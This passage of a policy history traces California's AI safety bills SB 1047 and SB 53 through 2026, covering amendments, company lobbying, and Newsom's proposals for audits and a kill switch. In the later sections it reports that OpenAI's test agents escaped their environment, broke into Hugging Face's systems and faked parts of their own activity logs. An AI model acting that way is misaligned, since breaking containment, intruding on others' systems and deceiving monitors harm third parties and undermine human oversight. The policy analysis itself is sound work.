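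A week later Wiener agreed to strengthen the bill at the request of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies would have to state the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and report when a model first crossed one. The committee's staff thought the public would learn more from these thresholds than from a description of testing procedures. OpenAI, for instance, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

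Other amendments required companies to report imminent threats within 24 hours and to disclose whether they could fully shut down the models they controlled. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have that ability. The committee also lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from. "We had to pick a number," his spokesman, Erik Mebust, later said.

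The most significant addition was a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030. The working group had called outside assessment essential, but much of its argument was about letting many independent researchers test AI models. The committee wanted a more formal process, with each company hiring an auditor to check whether it was following its own protocol. Staff compared companies that assessed themselves to students grading their own exams. They chose 2030 because qualified AI auditors were still scarce.

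To protect startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. It took the figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The working group had advised against this kind of limit.

The amended bill passed the committee 10–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that Diane Dixon, the Republican vice-chair, voted for it. Two Democrats and the other three Republicans did not vote.

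### What lawmakers had removed by September

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weakened it on 29 August. A longer set of amendments followed on 5 September. The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined on 11 September.

| Subject | After the July hearing | In September |
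|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used in-house | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services |
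| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| A model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable | Not a reportable incident |
| Ability to shut a model down | Company says whether it has it | No disclosure |
| Power to change which companies are covered | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

Amendments probably removed the audit requirement on 5 September. The committee's staff attributed the change to "recent amendments", which they said had gone into print late the previous week. But they were comparing the bill with its July version, so the Appropriations Committee may have removed the requirement a week earlier. Either way, it lasted less than two months.

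Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the individual cuts. Mebust told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, the trade association. When the reporter asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

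### Concessions that did not satisfy the trade groups

The business groups' letters explain some of the cuts. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations sent Wiener a long list of objections. They asked him to leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules, remove the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, and merge several overlapping definitions. They also wanted him to exclude dangers posed by information that was already public, and to let companies rely on the "model cards" they already published with new models. The September text made all five changes.

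Lawmakers partly granted other requests. The associations wanted the ban on false statements to apply only to intentional ones, and the final text exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The associations also wanted more time to investigate incidents. Lawmakers kept the 15-day limit but let companies correct their reports later.

The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but would still oppose SB 53 unless he amended it again. Their main complaint was that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models. They could cite both the working group and Newsom's veto message to support this, but the change they wanted would have given smaller companies more work. The Chamber of Progress, another opponent, meanwhile warned that SB 53 would burden startups.

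The associations also objected to sending the state a summary of in-house risks every three months, although the text let a company propose a different reasonable schedule. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error", but that was the maximum, and the bill tied the amount to the severity of the violation. Their complaint about the lack of time to correct mistakes was reasonable. Wiener had agreed in July to a 30-day grace period for the least serious violations, but the associations complained in their September letter that companies had no "right to cure", so this protection seems to have disappeared along with the higher penalties.

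In its July letter, the Chamber of Progress attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the SB 53 text then before the committee. The group may have been reading an earlier version.

By September, the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had also joined the opposition. After the bill passed, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked Newsom to veto it, Tech Policy Press reported.

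### A new sponsor and a broader coalition

Encode Justice, which by SB 53 also called itself Encode AI, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, but it is unclear why. The fund appears on neither the committee's 2025 list of supporters nor its list of opponents.

The sponsors' argument changed more than their names did. In 2024 the Action Fund cited a statement about human extinction. The Secure AI Project's July 2025 letter, written with a coalition of other groups, matched each of SB 53's main provisions with passages from the working group's report. The governor had asked for more evidence, and the Secure AI Project's co-founder Thomas Woodside described the transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that they would help lawmakers find out which dangers were real.

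The committee's list of supporters grew from 40 entries in July to 56 in September, though Encode appears three times under different names. No July supporter left the list after the cuts. Many of the new entries were groups concerned with children, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and ParentsTogether Action, which had also backed SB 1047. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups later wrote to Newsom that similar rules for social media could have made children safer, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Supporters of SB 1047 had made the same comparison.

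SEIU, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, three of the five labor organizations that had supported SB 1047, also supported SB 53. The other two, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the food workers' union UFCW, were not listed as supporters, and neither was the National Organization for Women. They had joined the 2024 campaign late, when a veto looked likely, and perhaps saw less need to help a bill with a better chance of becoming law.

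The University of California registered support for SB 53, although many of its researchers had opposed SB 1047. The university had something to gain, since the bill asked the state to put CalCompute there if possible. Senator Scott Wiener said more than one campus had already offered to host it. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had supported SB 1047, also backed the new bill. Russell complained in Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

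### Anthropic's endorsement

On 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He saw a good idea in it but feared that "all these precise tests would be too rigid" and would soon be out of date.

That describes the final SB 1047 poorly, since the bill let each developer choose its own tests. It fits the earlier versions better, though Amodei may also have been thinking of the rules the state would have written for auditors.

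SB 53 was much closer than SB 1047 to what Anthropic had wanted. It met three requests that lawmakers had refused in 2024, on the deadline for incident reports, the limits of whistleblower protection and customer checks for computing clusters. It also relied on each company's own safety plan, as Anthropic had proposed. It did not include the liability after a disaster that Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

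In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on testing and disclosure. Self-interest probably played a part in Anthropic's position, as it had with SB 1047, but Amodei also said the bill could have gone further.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Google said

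Accounts of the other companies' positions conflict. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that OpenAI and Meta had not publicly opposed the bill. But *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) referred to "several AI companies that lobbied against the bill", without naming them. KQED wrote after the signing that other AI developers "got behind Wiener's effort", giving Meta as its example.

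In July, Wiener wrote to firms including Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their views, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*. None of the three appears on either of the committee's lists.

Meta's statements are the clearest. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* quotes Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan as saying, before Newsom had decided, that the company supported balanced regulation and that "SB 53 is a step in that direction", though it could be improved. After the signing, another spokesman called the law "a positive step". Meta was therefore mildly favorable while the bill was still pending, but it never asked Newsom to sign.

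OpenAI was less supportive. In an August letter, it asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international safety rules as complying with California's. Industry Insider — California described the letter as a warning about duplicate and burdensome requirements, but OpenAI did not register opposition or call for a veto. When Newsom signed, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

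SB 53 has a narrow provision that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. This gave OpenAI part of what it had wanted and a reason to express approval publicly.

OpenAI and Meta neither endorsed nor publicly opposed SB 53, and Google took no public position. Nolan may still be right that some AI companies lobbied against the bill in private. Some AI companies belong to the associations that stayed opposed, but membership is weak evidence of a company's own position, since Anthropic, a TechNet member in 2024, endorsed SB 53 while TechNet opposed it.

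### Positions on both bills

The SB 53 positions in this table come from the committee's September list unless the last column gives another source. An organization marked "No public position found" may still have lobbied privately.

| Person or group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Sponsors | Wiener's 2024 announcement |
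| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | No public position found | Wiener's 2024 announcement |
| Secure AI Project | No public position found | Sponsor | None |
| SAG-AFTRA | Support | No public position found | The Verge |
| SEIU | Support | Support, through its California branch | The Verge |
| Elon Musk | Support | No public position found | Hetzner |
| xAI | No company position found; its head of legal signed a statement of support | No public position found | Axios |
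| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then favorable without endorsing | Support | Anthropic's two letters of 2024; KQED |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for changes; welcomed the law after signing | OpenAI's 2024 letter; Nolan |
| Meta | Opposed | Mildly favorable, without endorsing | The Markup; TechCrunch |
| Google | Opposed | No public position found | The Markup; San Francisco Public Press |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical after the signing; no registered position | The firm's 2024 letter; Nolan |
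| Y Combinator | Opposed | No public position found | The Markup |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer and Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| The eight House Democrats who wrote to Newsom | Opposed | No public position found | San Francisco Chronicle |
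| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed | No public position found; co-led the working group | Li's Fortune article; Bommasani and colleagues |

Musk's silence is a little surprising, because SB 53 required less of xAI than the bill he had supported. Li's is easier to understand, because her group deliberately avoided endorsing legislation in its report, and taking sides on a bill based on that report would have undermined that choice. Wiener's use of her group's work does not make her a supporter of SB 53.

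Andreessen Horowitz softened only slightly. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups. But he warned that it could still squeeze them out and that its biggest danger was the precedent of states regulating a national market. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had fought SB 1047 and since worked on AI policy in the White House, softened more. He called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices".

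### Why the opposition softened

Wiener's own explanation is that he stopped trying to make companies liable. He said on *Scaling Laws* that SB 1047 was "a liability law" and "that didn't fly", so he wrote a transparency law instead. His office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care that had made Meta worry about its open models, which explains Meta's change in position well. It probably also explains why so many startups that relied on such models stayed out of the debate over SB 53. Companies may still face some new lawsuits. Lily Li, a technology lawyer, told IAPP that consumers could use a company's disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive business practices.

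Liability doesn't explain Anthropic's endorsement, because Anthropic had asked for more liability. It also doesn't fully explain OpenAI's restraint, because OpenAI's main objection in 2024 was that safety rules should be federal, and SB 53 was still a state law.

The revenue threshold helped reduce opposition from startups, as McCune's remark suggests, although SB 1047 had also exempted nearly all startups and many had opposed it anyway. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million a year have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Wiener said on the podcast that these smaller companies would also have to publish a summary of their safety policy, but the committee's account of the law doesn't include that requirement. The threshold did not spare the largest companies, and San Francisco Public Press identified Anthropic, OpenAI,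 Google, Meta and xAI as the five Bay Area companies that had to comply in full.

The working group gave SB 53 an authority that SB 1047 never had. In 2024, Nancy Pelosi had told people to listen to Li, and now a group that Li helped lead was recommending transparency rules. Newsom could sign a bill that followed advice he had requested. Anthropic mentioned the group in its letter, and even the trade associations argued that Wiener should follow the group's report more closely.

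But the final bill departed from the report on audits and company size, so the report's authority cannot have come only from how closely the bill followed it. The report probably mattered most to Newsom and to legislators who wanted reassurance. OpenAI and Meta did not mention it in their statements after the signing.

Companies may also have feared stricter laws elsewhere. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill that set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required companies to report incidents within 72 hours. At the start of July the US Senate had voted 99–1 against a federal ban on state AI rules, so companies could no longer count on Congress to stop such laws soon. A mild California law could serve as a model for other states. OpenAI's praise for "harmonization" fits this explanation, but no company cited New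 York's bill as a reason for changing its position. McCune, by contrast, concluded that SB 53 would encourage 50 different sets of state rules.

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 was easy to obey. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and write safety protocols, so the law mostly required them to publish and follow plans they said they had. If they had fought it, they would have had to explain why they did not want to be held to their own promises. This and the lack of liability probably explain most of the change among the large companies. The working group then made it easier for Newsom to sign.

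### Whether the law became too weak

Some critics thought the companies had accepted SB 53 because it required too little of them. A news article, *California's newly signed AI law*, described a shift from "mandatory safety testing to voluntary disclosure" after a year of intense lobbying. It is fair to say that mandatory testing was dropped, but the disclosure is compulsory. The law lets the companies decide how much safety work they do.

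Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had reviewed the working group's draft, called SB 53 "a step forward". But he thought its penalties were weak, even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act, and wanted firmer minimum standards and technically sound outside evaluations. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is trivial for Google and 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that has to comply in full.

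SB 53 fines companies for breaking its rules, for example by hiding an incident or ignoring their own frameworks. San Francisco Public Press correctly calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per life, but the comparison is misleading because the fine would not be for the deaths. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, as they could before.

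The change to the rule on stolen weights is harder to defend. If a foreign government stole a company's frontier model, it could train away the safeguards and use the model to plan an attack. The July text would have required the company to tell the state about the theft, but the final law doesn't require it to report the theft itself until someone has died or been hurt, when a warning is much less useful. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that supported SB 53, said such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag". New York's bill required companies to report incidents that clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

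Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualified for whistleblower protection. The committee's staff noted that outside testers and auditors had lost their protection, although they may be the first to notice a problem. Wiener considers the whistleblower rules an important part of the law because California's existing protections apply only when someone reports a violation of the law, while SB 53 also covers dangers that are legal. Winshell and Wiener both have a point, since the law covers more kinds of warnings but protects fewer people. An engineer outside the safety team could probably still use the older law to report that a company had broken SB 53, but would have less protection when warning about a danger that broke no rule.

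On the Assembly side in September, Dixon, the Republican who had voted for SB 53 in July, asked Wiener how lawmakers could know that it would not stifle innovation. He answered that the bill was "very light touch" and that safety served innovation, because a disaster with no rules in place would provoke a much harsher reaction. His office also argued that SB 53 went further than European law by requiring companies to post their safety plans publicly, instead of giving them only to a government agency, and to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer about its safety controls.

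Interviewers asked Wiener whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. He said that it could, but that it would face a backlash, so he expected few or none to try. SB 53 is slightly stricter than he suggested, because a large developer has to write and follow some kind of framework, however modest.

Public embarrassment could plausibly discipline companies that sell to millions of people and compete for researchers who care about safety. It works less well when a company blacks out the important parts of its plan. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full version, but SB 53 gives the state no power to review what a company has removed. Wiener acknowledged that some companies might abuse this and said, "we'll have to deal with that as it comes." The public also cannot react to the risks of models that companies use only in-house, because the risk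 summaries are confidential.

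## How OpenAI and Governor Newsom changed position between 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenAI told California to leave AI safety to the federal government, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By the end of 2026, OpenAI was asking the state to make SB 53 stricter, and Newsom was promoting mandatory audits and giving the state power to shut models down. Both changed their positions most after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, but OpenAI had begun to change its approach to state laws a few months earlier.

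### A letter to Newsom and a subpoena to Encode

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still in the Assembly, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept other governments' safety rules in place of California's. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice. OpenAI had already signed the European code and agreed to work with a federal agency on testing its models, so under this proposal it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

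The New Republic pointed out that the European code is voluntary. OpenAI's proposal might also have deprived Californians of the safety plans that SB 53 requires companies to publish. OpenAI argued that duplicate rules would slow companies down without making anyone safer. It warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. Lawmakers granted only a narrow version of its request, which applied to federal reporting standards.

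That year OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, who had left the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to become general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. The subpoena covered "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's mild public statements on the bill, which it never formally opposed.

### Lobbying the states instead of waiting for Congress

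By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had dropped its main objection to SB 1047, that states should not regulate these risks at all. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Lehane described a new plan he called "reverse federalism". Because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade several large states to pass matching laws, which would then work as a national standard. California and New York already had such laws, and Illinois was next.

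Lehane said openly that he thought these Democratic states would regulate AI anyway, so the only question was what kind of rules they would choose. He modeled his approach on the technology industry's data privacy campaign, in which lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because the laws did not let people sue. The AI laws that Lehane favored likewise created little new liability.

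OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it was tougher than SB 53 in requiring third-party audits. Calvin says OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. He had expected the company to fight the audits and told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. He thought the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset" after a haphazard period. OpenAI endorsed the bill before the hack, so embarrassment over the hack cannot explain its decision.

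Lehane also said that OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, denied that one company had engineered his decisions and said nobody had "an outsized seat at this table".

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the hack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. About 700 agents took part, according to California's later complaint, and Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents with their own agents.

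The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the hack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law makes a developer report only a "critical safety incident", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized under four headings:

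- access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the harm was to data rather than people and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

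The rule on deception comes closest to what happened. METR, the nonprofit that tests models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts deception only in a test meant to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Mission Local therefore described the exception too broadly when it explained that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation and that these agents were taking a test. Snow's reading has stronger support in another condition of the final law, which requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably doubt that cheating on a test met that condition.

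A spokesperson for Snow's office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report on every cyberattack involving an AI company. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others on putting SB 53 into practice, concluded that California needed to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's advisers was Dean Ball, a policy writer who had fought SB 1047 and now works at OpenAI.

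Because OpenAI had no duty to report, the public depended on what it chose to reveal. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

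Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have applied, because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was probably right that its reporting requirements would have applied, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack.

OpenAI's newest models had almost certainly passed SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds by 2026. The hack fell far short of a critical harm, but the bill's final text would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of one, if the cause was, for example, a model acting on its own or a critical failure of technical controls.

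Agents that escape a test and attack another company fit both of those descriptions. OpenAI's own account would have made it difficult for the company to argue that the risk of a critical harm had not really gone up. In August it called the hack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

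It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. The bill would have banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating these models. Its other duties would still have applied, so OpenAI would have needed a safety plan before training began, and the state could have sued if the company had ignored the plan and a theft had resulted. That might have made OpenAI more careful.

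Calvin also thought mandatory audits could have helped. They would have been annual and started in 2026, so the first might not have been finished by July. They would also have checked whether OpenAI was following its own plan, which may not have anticipated hundreds of agents working together. A former OpenAI employee made a more modest claim, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. That seems fair, since by the summer of 2026 officials would at least have had some practice receiving reports and dealing with auditors.

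Newsom's office did not answer Wiener's argument directly. Gallegos said the question ignored SB 53, which she described as a law built to keep up with new threats. Her description has some basis. When Newsom signed the law, his office noted that it requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). But the legislature would still have to pass a new bill to require companies to report an incident like this one.

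### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI asked for such a bill. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the first large AI company to call for changes to SB 53. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models that were still in training or evaluation. The table compares its reported requests with the final text of SB 1047.

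| Subject | SB 1047 | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training or evaluation | Safety plan, security measures and shutdown capability before training | Monitoring for potential serious incidents |
| Incidents that matter | Those that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Conduct that could defeat another organization's security and compromise its confidential information |
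| Security | Protection of the model against theft and misuse | Stronger protection throughout development, including against models that get around internal controls |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | Not among its reported requests |
| Shutdown requirement | For copies the developer controls | Not among its reported requests |
| Reasonable care | Required, with lawsuits by the Attorney General | Not among its reported requests |

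In one respect OpenAI was asking for more than Wiener had in 2024. Under its definition, a model that could break into a single company and read its files would count as a potential serious incident, even without evidence that mass casualties or huge losses had become more likely. That definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face hack. But OpenAI asked for much less on enforcement, and it tailored the definition to the kind of incident it had just had. The definition might not cover a model that deceived its developers without attacking anyone else.

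OpenAI denied that this conflicted with its earlier calls for uniform rules. "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place," it wrote, as quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*. In 2025 it had wanted California to defer to rules made elsewhere, but now it wanted the state to improve its own law, presumably so that other states would copy the change.

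### Conviction or self-interest

Self-interest could fully explain OpenAI's request. The company was under intense criticism, and a company that has just had an accident looks more responsible if it asks for rules against such accidents. The rules would also have required little beyond what OpenAI already planned. On 26 August it reported that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. If the law required the same of Anthropic and Meta, they would bear the same burden.

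Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, went further and called the company's strategy a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that protect established firms from newcomers. OpenAI had written in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often could not, but it was asking the state to spare startups, and Nair reported that the national rules it wanted would exempt them too. Rules that exempt startups would do little to protect established firms from them. The rules could still burden large competitors, though those competitors mostly had the same problem with escaping agents.

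On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California AI bills, including two on auditing, and called on Congress to make safety rules for advanced AI mandatory (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). Newsom signed the two auditing bills the same day, so the endorsement came too late to affect them much.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of hiding what it knew. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. In the complaint, he also says the company "thwarted" his investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's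 spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab had found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

No court has yet tested these allegations. If true, they are the best evidence against OpenAI's sincerity, because a company that wanted the state to know more about such incidents could have told it. The suit also shows how little SB 53 helped the state, since Bonta relied on California's broad laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

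The evidence that OpenAI changed its position out of conviction is its endorsement of the Illinois audits, which came before it faced a scandal. But even that endorsement was part of a plan to get laws the company could live with. OpenAI has probably come to accept that states will regulate it and that some rules on testing are sensible. It has not shown that it would accept the state's power to sue it for carelessness, the part of SB 1047 it had most reason to fear.

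### Newsom returns to audits and the kill switch

The two auditing bills that Newsom signed on 9 September provided for outside checks on AI but did not require companies to use them. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

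Nine days later Newsom issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It set deadlines in May and December 2027 for state officials to put the two laws into effect. It also told the Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on whether four further changes were feasible and likely to work:

- making large frontier developers host independent verifiers inside their labs
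- having independent organizations verify the safety documents that companies file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control

SB 1047 had included both an audit and a shutdown requirement, and permanent verifiers inside a lab would be more intrusive than a yearly audit. Only the legislature could impose these measures on companies, so the order did not. But Newsom was asking officials how to do things he had refused to sign into law two years earlier. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called it a "change of tune" and reported that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

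The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days late. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), four outside experts advised on them: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The table compares the main proposals with the bill Newsom vetoed, using the announcement, Newsweek and a detailed list in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

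| Subject | SB 1047 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Reasonable care, judged partly by the company's own plan | Baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Testing from training to release by licensed auditors, whom the state might assign |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must demonstrate this, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
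| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours for most incidents, 24 for imminent catastrophic risks |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors and advisers | Extends SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees |
| CalCompute | A plan, if the budget funds it | Money from a surcharge on auditors' fees |
| AI that designs new AI | No specific rule | Disclosure of the computing power used, and a state power to cap the practice |

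The recommendations are stricter than SB 1047 on nearly every subject in the table. Under the 2024 bill, the Attorney General would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous model. Under the recommendations, state officials could order the stop themselves if a company refused to act. Having the state assign auditors addresses a weakness that SB 1047 also had. Rif Saurous of METR told a Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because they wanted to be invited back.

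Newsom can claim some consistency. His veto message complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and the new baseline standards would apply to every AI company. He had also asked for evidence that the risks were real, and the hack provided some. But the same message said California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and people were already debating the dangers of losing control of a model in 2024. The biggest change by 2026 was that more people believed those dangers were real.

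Newsom's presidential hopes don't explain his change of position on their own. Commentators had used them to explain the veto, and Kuang described him as a likely candidate for 2028 when Newsom revived the kill switch. The same ambition could lead to opposite decisions only if the politics had changed in between, and they probably had. The hacks had alarmed the public, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Newsom could therefore be tougher on the companies with less fear of looking hostile to innovation.

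Newsom also made his strictest proposals when he was about to leave office. Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes over in January 2027. Becerra will almost certainly have to decide whether to sign them, with the companies lobbying him as they once lobbied Newsom. He has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic said it was encouraged by the recommendations' attention to independent evaluation. The statement came from its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had earlier helped lead Newsom's first AI working group.

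## Campaign money, federal preemption and Scott Wiener's election to Congress

After Newsom signed SB 53, the argument over state AI laws moved to Washington and the 2026 elections. Companies and investors who disliked these laws wanted the federal government to override them, and both sides built political committees with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026, with help from a group that Anthropic partly funds.

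### Three attempts to override the states

The first attempt at federal preemption came in the spring of 2025, while SB 53 was still in the legislature. The US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have preempted state laws without replacing them with federal AI rules.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, while the other 52 Republicans voted with the entire Democratic side. The New Republic attributed the margin to the popularity of state AI laws, which protect people from harms such as scams and deepfakes.

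That explanation is probably incomplete, because Republican leaders in Congress soon tried again, this time by seeking to put a ten-year ban into the annual defense bill. When that failed too, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to "look for other places" for it. Wiener compared the idea to *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back". The 99–1 vote is good evidence that senators did not want the ban they voted on, but much weaker evidence that they would reject a federal law that replaced state standards with some of its own.

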